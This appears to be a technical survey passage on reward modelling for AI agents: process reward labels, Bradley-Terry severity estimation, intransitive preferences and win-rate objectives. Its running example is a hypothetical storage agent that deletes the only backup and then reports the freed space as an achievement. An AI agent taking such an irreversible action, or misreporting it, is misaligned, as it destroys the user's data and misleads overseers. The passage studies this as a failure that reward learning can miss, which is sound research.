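A designer can also train a process reward model, which learns from labels for each step, instead of inferring step rewards from complete trajectories. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge the individual steps of agents that use tools, partly because a tool call can have effects that the agent cannot undo. Experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories as +1 for useful, 0 for neutral or exploratory, and −1 for wrong or harmful. Two experts working separately agreed on 89.1% of the labels. Three leading models that supplied reference labels agreed with the final human labels only 67% to 72% of the time.

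The 20 models in the main test tended to give positive labels and often confused exploratory steps with mistakes. The tendency to approve steps is dangerous when the aim is to find one bad action among 200. Still, when a system had to choose among several of its own attempts at a task, combining step scores with an outcome score led to better choices than using the outcome score alone.

Step labels do not always isolate the original mistake. Under Fan and colleagues' rules, once a step is wrong, later steps that depend on it are also labeled wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated subtask. In the storage example, the deletion would receive −1, and so would a final report that presented the freed space as an achievement. This rule makes the labels more consistent, but it again penalizes several steps for one mistake.

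Finding the decisive step to label can also require substantial knowledge of the subject, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that AgenTracer, a model that identifies the decisive error in a run, was trained on about 2,500 failed trajectories with labelled steps. At one deletion per 1,000 runs, the storage company would need about 2.5 million ordinary runs to collect that many deletions. Even then, labels like those in AgentProcessBench would give deleting the only backup the same −1 as repeating a failed search.

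## What comparisons reveal about how bad a harm is

Labeling both a failed search and a lost backup −1 doesn't show how much worse the lost backup is, and comparisons can have the same problem. Suppose a judge who never makes mistakes compares three runs of the storage agent. She prefers a clean run to one that repeats a failed search, and she prefers both to the run that deletes the backup. Scores of 0, −1 and −2 fit her verdicts, and so do scores of 0, −1 and −1,000,000. Her verdicts give the order of the runs (ordinal information) but not the distances between them, which cardinal information would also include.

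### Reading severity from upsets

The Bradley-Terry model gets distances from upsets, the comparisons that the worse run wins. As the gap between two scores grows, upsets become rare, and the storage company has to wait longer to see one, because only about one of its pairs in 500 is mixed:

| Score gap | Upsets in mixed pairs | Comparisons collected per expected upset |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 4 | 2,000 |
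| 5 | 1 in 150 | 75,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 11 million |

Even an exact upset rate might not measure severity. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare an answer with an obvious spelling error to one that gives dangerous medical advice. Judges would almost always prefer a correct answer to either one, so the model would treat the two faults as equally important. Real datasets also tend to include each pair only once, so the learner has to estimate the upset rate from other pairs.

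A judge may also prefer the destructive run because they overlooked the harm. If judges miss the deletion in 5% of mixed pairs and choose the destructive run each time, the fitted reward gap is 2.9, whether the backup held a day's work or the company's entire records. A harmless but obvious typo could get a larger penalty because judges would miss it less often.

### When the harmful run always loses

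Suppose the company collects 20 mixed pairs and the run with the deletion loses all of them. If the score gap is $g$, the model gives this result a probability of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}\right)^{20}$$

The probability of all 20 losses is 87% for a score gap of 5 and 99.9% for a gap of 10, and it keeps rising as the gap grows. Maximum likelihood chooses the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable, so it gives no finite estimate of the gap. At 95% confidence, the 20 losses rule out only gaps below about 1.8.

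In practice, the designer stops training at some point or adds regularisation, a penalty on large scores. Suppose the learner adds $\lambda g^2/2$ to the total loss over the 20 pairs. The designer's choice of λ then determines the gap:

| λ | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 5.8 |
| 0.001 | 7.8 |

This calculation does not include the value of the backup. A run that gives a folder an ugly name would get the same penalty if it lost 20 comparisons out of 20.

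Theorists avoid the problem by assuming a limit on the scores. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) assume that every score is within a known distance of zero. They show that the worst-case error is infinite without such a limit, and relate this to the difficulty of estimating very small probabilities. But a designer who sets this limit has already decided how bad the worst harm can be.

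It might help to have judges compare intermediate harms, such as losing one file with losing a folder, then a folder with a project, and so on up to the backup. At each step, judges might prefer the larger loss often enough for the model to estimate the gap, and the model would then add the gaps together. However, the errors would add up too. Shah and colleagues found that with $d$ items, comparing each one only with its neighbours makes the worst-case squared error grow at least as fast as $d^3$, while spreading the same number of comparisons over all pairs makes it grow as $d^2$. The total would also still measure how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with what the company loses.

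### What a wrong severity does to a policy

The size of the learned penalty matters mainly when the agent has to decide whether to take a risk. If the agent knows which folder holds the backup, leaving that folder alone scores higher whether the penalty is 6 points or 1,000.

Suppose the agent can take a shortcut by deleting unlabelled folders without opening them. This saves time worth 1 point in every run, but with probability $q$ it also destroys the backup, at a loss of $L$ points. The expected gain is $1 - qL$, so the shortcut is worth taking only if $q$ is below $1/L$. If the true loss is 1,000, the agent should accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, but if it learns a loss of 6, it will accept up to 1 in 6. At a risk of 1 in 100, the shortcut's expected gain is −9 points, but under the learned reward it is +0.94.

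Testing the reward model on new comparisons is unlikely to reveal this error, because the model will predict that the destructive run nearly always loses whether it assigns that run a loss of 6 or 1,000. Later training stages can also discard information about severity. A win rate cannot fall below zero however large the loss, and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which rewards each run relative to other runs on the same prompt, usually rescales the differences between their rewards.

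### When comparing beats scoring

A designer who wants to know the size of a harm could ask judges for a number. The usual objection is that people are better at comparing than at scoring, and there is good evidence for this. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, and chance decided whether a worker compared pairs or gave numbers. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could count errors in the same way. Their 2015 paper reports these error rates:

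| Task | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |

The search results and taglines had no correct answers, so for those tasks the figures measure how often workers disagreed. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) later applied a statistical test and found that direct comparisons and converted ratings follow different distributions.

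A lower error rate per judgement does not settle which method gives better estimates, since a comparison conveys at most one bit and a number can convey more. Shah and colleagues therefore modelled both. Each of $d$ items has a true value between $-B$ and $B$. A judge who scores an item reports its value plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, while a judge who compares two items perceives the difference between their values plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $n$ judgements spread evenly, and $n$ large enough, the worst-case average squared error per item is

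$$\text{scoring: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad \text{comparing: at most } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

Here κ is the chance that an item at the top of the range beats one at the bottom, multiplied by the chance that it loses. Both methods' errors shrink at the same rate as more judgements are collected, so the choice between methods depends only on how noisy each one is and on the range of values. The authors suggest first measuring the noise by trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

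The range matters a great deal for rare harms. If $B$ equals σ, the worst item beats the best about 2% of the time, and the formula guarantees that comparing is better only if scoring is about 100 times as noisy. If $B$ is three times σ, the worst item beats the best about once in a billion comparisons, and scoring would have to be about two billion times as noisy. The paper acknowledges that its bounds are loose when values differ greatly relative to the noise, so comparing could still be better when scoring is much less noisy than that. But the guarantee is useless for a harm as extreme as a lost backup, whereas the error from scoring does not depend on the range.

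The experiments do not fill this gap. In three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues estimated the items' actual values from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons ranked the items more accurately in all three tasks but estimated their values more accurately in only two. None of the tasks involved an outcome a thousand times worse than the others.

An ordinary rating scale would not solve the problem either. On a scale from one to five, a run that accomplishes nothing and a run that destroys the backup may both get a one. Whitfill and Slocum also note that a run rated one is not necessarily five times worse than a run rated five. To express severity, a judge needs an open-ended scale with a meaningful unit, such as money or hours of lost work.

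### An impossibility theorem for ordinal data

Whitfill and Slocum proved that ordinal verdicts, which record only which of two responses to the same prompt is better, cannot always identify the best model. In their setup, a model assigns a probability to each possible response to each prompt. A developer can rank any two models, and the ranking is transitive, continuous (it has no sudden jumps) and independent (mixing the same third model into two options does not change which one is better). If the training data contain only ordinal verdicts, no algorithm can select the most preferred available model for every possible developer and every set of available models.

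The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for more storage space, and only model A leaves the backup alone. The other prompt asks for a summary, and model B writes the clearer one. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt, so their comparison data are identical. But one cares more about the backup and the other about the summary. Any algorithm selects the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

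This is a worst-case result. If one available model gives the best response to every prompt, there is no trade-off and the verdicts are enough. The theorem also assumes that the data contain no information about how strongly the developer prefers one response. Upset rates would provide that information if the Bradley-Terry model correctly described how they depend on strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum argue separately that it does not, using the spelling example and evidence that people's stated strengths of preference do not follow the logistic distribution. The second argument is less convincing, because the Bradley-Terry model describes how verdicts vary on a single pair and does not predict how strengths vary between pairs.

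The theorem does not rule out every kind of pairwise judgement. In Whitfill and Slocum's remedy, the judge still sees two responses but states how much she would pay to get the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements about chatbot answers, with no real payments, and adapted Direct Preference Optimization to learn from the prices. Labellers reported that naming a price took only about 6–10% longer than choosing the better response.

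In the most direct test, labellers compared pairs of models that differed on three prompts. In 90% of 401 cases, training on prices favoured the model that the labeller preferred, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. The difference was larger in a simulation with known rewards. The version trained on reward differences did better after 2,000 steps than the ordinary version did after more than 14,000.

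A chatbot trained on real prices gave the preferred response about as often as one trained on choices (51.6% against 51.1%), but the gap widened when each case was weighted by its price (56.7% against 52.8%). The chatbot trained on prices did worse on questions of style, as one would expect if its training gave priority to costlier faults. These results support asking judges how strongly they prefer a response, though the data came from ordinary conversations. One of the paper's examples of a high price involves a reply containing only a spreadsheet error message. To put a price on a lost backup, a judge would need to know what the company stored in it.

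### Comparing gambles

Judges can also show how severe a harm is by comparing risks. Suppose the slow, safe run is worth 0, the shortcut is worth 1 if it does no damage, and losing the backup subtracts $L$ points. The judge chooses between the safe run and a shortcut that has probability $q$ of losing the backup. If she values gambles by their average outcome, she chooses the shortcut whenever $q$ is below $1/L$. If she refuses a risk of 1 in 500 but accepts 1 in 2,000, the loss is between 500 and 2,000 times the gain.

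Each answer is still a choice between two options, but it bounds a ratio. If $L$ could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000, about five well-chosen questions to a consistent judge would be enough to estimate it to within a factor of two. By contrast, estimating a gap of 10 from upsets would take tens of thousands of mixed pairs.

In an appendix, Whitfill and Slocum prove that a full set of preferences over mixtures of models determines the reward up to a common scale and a constant for each prompt. Neither the scale nor the constants affect how many times larger one loss is than another. But the gambles have to span different prompts, because the two developers in the impossibility proof agree about every gamble within a single prompt and still disagree about which model is better.

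Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery choices only as a subject for future work, so their experiments do not show how well people would answer such questions. A judge might treat risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 as equally negligible, which would make the inferred loss wrong by a factor of ten. She might also refuse any risk to the backup, in which case her answers would give only a lower bound on $L$. Someone also has to think of the harm before asking about it.

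### Margins and comparisons of preferences

Another way to record severity is to attach a margin to each verdict, a number that indicates how much better the winner is. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, describe two ways in which earlier work uses margins. One subtracts the margin $m$ from the score gap before calculating the loss:

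$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(g-m)}}$$

Multiplying the ordinary loss by $m$ is equivalent to repeating the comparison $m$ times, and for extreme harms it gives very different results from subtracting a margin of $m$. In the example with 20 mixed pairs, multiplying the loss by 1,000 has the same effect as dividing λ by 1,000, so if λ is 1, the learned gap rises only from 2.1 to 7.8. Subtracting a margin of 1,000 gives a gap of about 1,003 when λ is 0.001 but only about 20 when λ is 1, so strong regularisation can remove most of the effect of even a correct margin.

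Margins usually come from ratings, which people may use inconsistently. Chittepu and colleagues instead ask which of two preferences is stronger. If a judge prefers A to B and C to D, and considers the first preference stronger, then

$$r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D)$$

where $r$ is the reward. During training, the weaker preference's current gap serves as the margin for the stronger one. The idea comes from MACBETH, a decision-analysis method that builds a numerical scale from judgements about differences.

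A verdict of this kind can show that the gap in badness between losing the backup and writing a confusing report is larger than the gap between a failed search and a successful one, but not how much larger. Judges could find a ratio by identifying a series of harms, each twice as bad as the last, but reaching a factor of 1,000 would take about ten doublings. Chittepu and colleagues also cap the margins at a fixed maximum because training was unstable without one, so the margin itself cannot distinguish among the most severe harms.

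They tested the method on a small language model using UltraFeedback, and used its ratings to calculate which preferences were stronger. On the safety questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 71.5% without margins to 81.9%. Using the differences in ratings directly as margins gave 75.7%. When GPT-4.1-mini judged which preferences were stronger, accuracy on the safety questions was 62.5%, slightly below the 64.1% without margins, though the small model's answers still improved by other measures. The safety gain therefore depended on labels that a designer would not normally have.

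### When the ranking is right but the weight is wrong

Even when a reward model ranks every safe run above every unsafe one, the designer may still have to decide how much weight to give safety. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study comparisons from many users who have different goals but share safety rules. They model each user's reward as a personal component plus a shared penalty of $-K$ for any unsafe step.

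If $K$ is more than twice the number of steps times the largest personal reward or penalty per step, no amount of useful work can outweigh an unsafe step. For a 200-step run in which steps are worth at most 0.1 either way, $K$ must exceed 40. All users then prefer any safe run to any unsafe one, and Lin and Brown prove that a reward model learned from unlimited comparisons will also score every safe run above every unsafe one.

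The designer then wants to use this learned reward $\hat{r}$ to keep an agent safe on a new task, whose own reward $r_{\text{new}}$ ignores safety. The obvious approach is a weighted sum:

$$(1-\omega)\,r_{\text{new}} + \omega\,\hat{r}$$

The theorem concerns only the order of the runs, so it does not determine the weight ω. Lin and Brown tried different weights in six simulated robot environments. In many cases the agent either did the task well or avoided safety violations, but not both. With equal weights, violations fell to zero in three environments. In a fourth, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the agent earned only 44% of the reward of a method that knew the true safety rule, and still committed 11% as many violations as an agent trained on the task alone.

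Besides the scale of the safety penalty, another problem was that the learned reward included the users' personal goals, which could conflict with the new task, especially when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. When Lin and Brown used comparisons based on safety alone, simply adding the learned reward to the task reward worked almost as well as knowing the true safety rule. A rough weight may therefore be enough when a task can be done well without taking risks.

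Their own method learns a set of skills from the users' preferences, then trains the agent to choose among those skills using only the task reward, so it never adds the two rewards together. The agent can pursue the new task freely, but mostly through behaviour that some user would have approved. On average, it earned 92–93% as much reward as the method that knew the safety rule and committed 2–3% as many violations as the agent trained on the task alone.

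This method still has a setting that trades performance against safety, though the results were less sensitive to it than to ω. The method also depends on judges noticing unsafe steps. The main experiments used simulated users who applied the safety rule correctly, and violations increased when Lin and Brown randomly reversed some of the verdicts. Half of the agents that generated the training runs had learned without any safety penalty, so unsafe behaviour was probably far more common in the data than one run in 1,000.

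## When preferences between trajectories are not transitive

If a reward model gives each run one number, and run A scores above run B and B above run C, then A must score above C. A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If she prefers C to A instead, her preferences form a cycle, and no set of scores can fit them all. A run that destroys the backup can be part of such a cycle even when the judge has noticed the damage and counted it against the run.

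### Degrees of transitivity

The same judge may give different verdicts on the same pair, so statisticians define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose A beats B in 75% of comparisons and B beats C in 67%. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) defines three degrees of stochastic transitivity, which set different minimums for how often A must beat C. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than all of them:

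| Assumption | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 67% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 75% |
| Bradley-Terry model | Exactly 86% |

The exact figure follows from the model's rule that odds multiply. Preferences that fit the model therefore satisfy strong transitivity, but the reverse is not always true.

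For example, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to compare the answers of 20 chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model would predict that GPT-4-Turbo wins 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%. This result departs from the model without violating strong transitivity, and a single score still puts the three chatbots in a sensible order.

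A cycle, in which each item beats the next more than half the time, violates even weak transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) warns that Bradley-Terry results can then be hard to interpret.

### A cycle that includes the destructive run

Suppose the storage agent produces three runs. Run A archives every old project at a moderate speed but deletes the only backup. Run B archives most of the projects and works slowly, because it checks each folder before touching it. Run C archives only a few projects, quickly and with fewer checks, but does no damage. They rank as follows:

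| Run | Completeness | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A judge who compares runs on completeness, speed and safety, and prefers whichever is better on at least two, can have nontransitive preferences. For example, A might beat B on completeness and speed, B beat C on completeness and safety, and C beat A on speed and safety. The judge then prefers A to B, although A is the least safe of the three runs and B is the safest. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses the same kind of rule as an example, and credits May with observing in 1954 that preferences based on several features are often nontransitive.

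If the company collects equal numbers of these three comparisons, each run wins half of the comparisons it appears in. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three runs the same score, so it predicts the verdicts no better than guessing. The learned reward contains no penalty for deleting the backup, although the judge considered safety in every comparison.

Showing the judge more mixed pairs can make this worse. The earlier argument for doing so assumed that a single score can represent the judge's preferences. Suppose the company doubles the A–B and A–C comparisons, because those pairs contain the deletion, but not the B–C comparisons. The best fit then puts C first, A 0.53 points below C, and B another 0.53 points below A. The destructive run, A, now scores above the safest run, B, because B's losses to A have doubled while its wins over C have not.

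### Putting serious harm first

The cycle disappears if every run with a serious harm loses to every run without one. A then loses to both B and C, and B still beats C, so the order is B, C, A. Under this rule no cycle can contain both harmful and harmless runs, because such a cycle would require a harmful run to beat a harmless one. Harmless runs can still form cycles among themselves, but those cycles do not affect whether the reward model penalises the deletion.

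Real judges may not follow such a rule, since some might still prefer a destructive run to one that failed at its task.

The rule also needs a fixed boundary for what counts as serious. Suppose each run in a series archives one more project than the run before it but also loses a few more files. A judge comparing each run with the next might treat a few files as negligible and prefer the more complete run every time. She might still reject the last run, which has lost thousands of files, when she compares it directly with the first. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism, in which differences too small for a judge to notice add up and produce a cycle.

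### Cycles from several judges and from noise

Pooling the verdicts of several judges can also produce a cycle, even when each judge is consistent. Suppose one judge cares only about completeness, another only about speed and a third only about safety. Each ranks the three storage runs transitively, but by majority vote A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is the Condorcet paradox. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the same pattern of three rankings.

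An AI judge may behave like such a group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's apparently inconsistent choices may come from mixing several orderings, each coherent on its own.

Automatic measurements can conflict in the same way. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared pairs of language models on a multiple-choice exam by taking a vote among three metrics at a time, such as accuracy, running time and output length. It concluded that cycles are probably widespread when both accuracy and efficiency count.

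Some cycles are only noise. A judge who flips a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time. Even a judge who fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the 75%, 67% and 86% chances in the earlier table, produces one 14% of the time if she judges each pair once. These cycles become rarer as she repeats her judgements and the company averages them. Repetition doesn't reduce position bias, a tendency to favour whichever item comes first or last, unless the company also swaps the order.

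The remedy depends on why the preferences are intransitive. Repeating comparisons reduces noise, and swapping the order of the two trajectories counters position bias. The company can learn a separate score for each judge if the problem comes from pooling judges, or ask about each criterion separately if the criteria conflict. In the storage example, a score learned from safety verdicts alone would rank the destructive run last.

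### A Bradley-Terry fit as a Borda count

A Bradley-Terry fit to cyclic data still produces scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that it ranks items by their Borda scores. The Borda count is a voting rule from the eighteenth century, and in this setting a run's Borda score is its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the pool. At the best fit, every run $y$ satisfies

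$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right]$$

where $r$ is the learned score and $z$ is the random opponent. The right-hand side is the model's predicted win rate for $y$, averaged over opponents. It rises with $r(y)$, so a run with a higher Borda score must also have a higher learned score. The proof assumes that the learner knows the true preference probability for every pair, can give each run any score, and reaches a finite best fit. A neural network trained on a sample of comparisons will only approximate the result.

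With a cycle, a run's Borda score depends heavily on its opponents. Suppose runs like A are very rare, and the rest of the pool consists of runs like B and runs like C. Counting a comparison between two runs of the same kind as half a win, the Borda scores are:

| Pool | Runs like A (backup deleted) | Runs like B (safest) | Runs like C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% like B, 30% like C | 70% | 65% | 15% |
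| 30% like B, 70% like C | 30% | 85% | 35% |

The destructive run gets the highest score in the first pool and the lowest in the second, even though the judge's preferences are the same in both. If training makes the agent more careful, so that more of its runs resemble B, the next reward model may favour deleting the backup.

Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of others. They also note that many developers reduce the verdicts on each pair to a majority vote before fitting. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. This rule cannot separate the three storage runs, because each beats exactly one other.

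If serious harm is the first criterion in each comparison, every harmless run beats all the harmful ones, and a harmful run can beat only other harmful runs. Every harmless run therefore has a higher Borda score than every harmful one, whatever the mix of runs in the pool.

### Separating scores from cycles with HodgeRank

A designer can measure how much of the data a score explains. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed the method now known as HodgeRank. It starts with a number $Y_{ij}$ for each pair, such as the share of judges who prefer $i$ to $j$ minus the share who prefer $j$ to $i$. It then finds the scores $s$ that minimise

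$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left(s_i - s_j - Y_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons of that pair. The differences between the fitted scores are the part of the data that a ranking can explain, and the remainder is the cyclic part. Jiang and colleagues call the size of this remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. When every pair has the same number of comparisons and each verdict is simply a win or a loss, the ranking is the Borda count again.

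In the original three-run example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1. The margins around the loop add up to 3, the fitted scores are all zero, and the cyclic part accounts for all of the data. If serious harm always loses, B beats A instead, and the fitted scores become 2/3 for B, 0 for C and −2/3 for A. These scores explain 89% of the squared margins.

The remaining 11% arises because B's margin over A is 1, while B's margin over C and C's margin over A add up to 2. It does not indicate a cycle. Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish inconsistent margins from intransitive preferences. If the designer instead uses the log-odds as the margin, preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model leave no remainder.

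HodgeRank also separates inconsistencies within groups of three from those that appear only in longer loops. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if nearly all the inconsistencies are within groups of three, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the broad ranking is sound. For instance, gourmets might disagree about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza while nearly all preferring caviar to any of them. Similarly, cycles among ordinary storage runs would give little reason to doubt a ranking that puts all of those runs above the destructive one.

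But a small remainder can be misleading when harm is rare. In the storage example, mixed pairs carry only 0.2% of the weight, so a cycle through the destructive runs would barely affect the total. If the company draws fresh runs for every pair, the data contain no loops, and scores can fit every margin perfectly whatever the judge's preferences are. To detect a cycle, the company has to compare several runs with one another, including some that delete the backup.

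If the cyclic part is large, the designer can use a model that predicts the preference for each pair directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) does this with cycles built from UltraFeedback's ratings.

### How often AI judges produce cycles

Xu and colleagues measured cycles on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions for chatbots. For each instruction, a judge compared the answers of three chatbots in pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged its preferences. They repeated this for four sets of three chatbots, some closely matched and some far apart. In one count, they treated an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and included inconsistent patterns such as A beating B while C ties with both. The ranges cover the four sets:

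| Judge | Instructions with a cycle, no ties allowed | Instructions with any inconsistency, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.25–2.86% | 3.98–8.45% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.25–1.99% | 20.87–22.86% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles, 23, when all three chatbots were similar in quality. In 22 of these, it had reversed its preference on at least one pair when the order of the pair changed. Average win rates across all 20 chatbots contained no cycles, but one cycle appeared when the researchers used a single judgement per pair in a random order.

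Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. Giving it a checklist of questions about the instruction left the number at 23. The checklist result is weak evidence about how a rule that puts serious harm first would affect cycles, because an automatically generated checklist is much vaguer than an instruction to reject any run that destroys data.

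A judge whose preferences contain few cycles can still judge badly. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo produced so few cycles because it relied on fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers. In the storage example, a judge who always prefers the run that frees more space has transitive preferences but may choose the destructive run every time.

Newer judges do not necessarily produce fewer cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that judgments of long answers to questions violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

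Yu and colleagues also used AlpacaEval. Their judge compared seven answers to each question in both orders, and they counted a verdict that flipped with the order as a tie. They report a much higher figure for Qwen2.5-Max, 67.96%, but it is the share of answers that belong to a group in which a chain of wins and ties leads from any answer to any other. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently except that the last beats the first, that one verdict puts all seven in such a group, though only 5 of the 35 possible sets of three form a cycle.

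They then removed the conflicting verdicts, about 20% of the data, and trained a smaller judge on the rest. Its figure was 50.50%, compared with 64.28% for a judge trained on all the data. Agreement with people was slightly higher, at 67.1% compared with 66.5%. But this cleaning could discard evidence of harm. The method ranks the answers within each group by number of wins and removes verdicts that disagree with the ranking. The three storage runs have one win each, so the method would treat them as tied and remove all three verdicts, including the one against the destructive run.

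All these measurements concern single responses, and a search found no reported cycle rates for agent trajectories. Trajectories might produce more cycles, since long runs can differ in more ways than chatbot answers do, and judges may be unable to compare some pairs. But a judge who notices that one run lost a backup would see a large difference between the two runs, and GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer cycles when the chatbots differed more in quality. The storage company could measure the cycle rate by staging a few deletions in a copy of its system. Comparing 30 runs with one another in both orders would take 870 judgements, and the company would then count the cycles that contain both a destructive run and a harmless one.

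## Preference models without a scalar reward, and the win-rate objective

A general preference model directly predicts which of two runs will be preferred, so it can fit cyclic preferences, which a single score per run cannot represent. It doesn't produce a reward to maximise, so designers usually combine it with a win-rate objective. Under that objective, the severity of a rare harm has almost no effect on which policy training selects.

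### Representing a cycle with vectors

The simplest general preference model is a language model that reads both runs and outputs the probability that one is preferred to the other. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that comparing every pair among 30 runs this way takes 435 readings, and that the prediction can change when the two runs swap places. The paper's own model reads each run once and gives it a list of numbers, or embedding, instead of a single score.

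In the smallest version, each run has two numbers, $u$ and $v$. The log-odds that run $i$ beats run $j$ are

$$s(i \succ j) = u_i v_j - v_i u_j$$

Swapping the runs reverses the sign, so the two predictions always agree. If $v$ is 1 for every run, the formula becomes $u_i - u_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

The formula can be pictured by drawing each run as an arrow with coordinates $(u, v)$. A run beats every run that lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. In the earlier cycle of storage runs, A is the most complete but deletes the backup, B is the safest, and C is the fastest. If A, B and C are arrows of length 1, placed anticlockwise 120° apart, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability of 70%. Longer arrows make the preferences stronger.

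With longer lists, the model does the same calculation for each pair of numbers and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2k$ numbers per run are enough to reproduce any pattern of log-odds among $k$ runs.

The model predicted 100% of the test verdicts in four sets of cyclic preferences built from UltraFeedback's ratings, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted 50.0% to 62.9%. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same dataset. The Bradley-Terry scores are about as good as one could expect, because any ranking of three items in a cycle gets at least one of the three pairs wrong.

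On RewardBench, the general model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one, but this advantage did not extend to the safety questions. On those, the small general models scored 84.2–85.5%, compared with 85.7% for Bradley-Terry, and the larger ones scored 90.7–91.6%, compared with 91.5%. Perhaps judges' preferences on safety questions contain few cycles, so a more flexible model adds little.

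### A policy that no other policy beats

A preference model compares runs, but training has to choose a policy. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, look for the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the win rate of policy $\pi$ against policy $\pi'$. A policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%. The solution guarantees 50%, so no other policy beats it more than half the time. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium.

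During training, the program generates one response from the current policy and another from an opponent, such as a blend of the current policy and the starting policy. The preference model estimates the first response's chance of winning, which is used as that response's reward. Munos and colleagues tried this on text summarisation. With a larger language model as the judge, the best version beat ordinary reward learning in 60% of comparisons. They caution that the experiment was not meant to show which approach is better, since the two used different learned models.

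Nash learning also avoids the earlier problem of fitted scores that change with the mix of runs in the comparison pool. A preference model with enough data learns the same probability for each pair regardless of the pool. With limited data, it can still be inaccurate on pairs that are rare in its training data, such as pairs in which a run deletes a backup.

The equilibrium policy may still do harm. If A, B and C beat one another equally often in a cycle, the policy produces each run a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. The agent then deletes the backup in a third of its runs, even though the model has learned every preference correctly. If the judge instead prefers any run without a deletion to any run with one, B beats both of the others, and the equilibrium policy always produces B.

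### A rare disaster under the win-rate objective

Even a judge who always rejects the deletion may not be enough when the deletion is rare. Suppose a safe policy opens every unlabelled folder before deleting it. A risky policy skips this check, which makes its runs faster, but in 1 run in 1,000 it deletes the backup. Judges prefer the risky run with probability $a$ when nothing goes wrong, and they always prefer the safe run when the backup is gone. The risky policy's win rate is

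$$0.999 \times a + 0.001 \times 0 = 0.999a$$

This exceeds 50% whenever $a$ is above about 0.5005. If judges prefer the faster run 60% of the time, the risky policy wins 59.94% of comparisons, and the objective selects it. The value of the backup does not appear anywhere in the calculation. The required preference for speed stays modest even when the deletion is fairly common:

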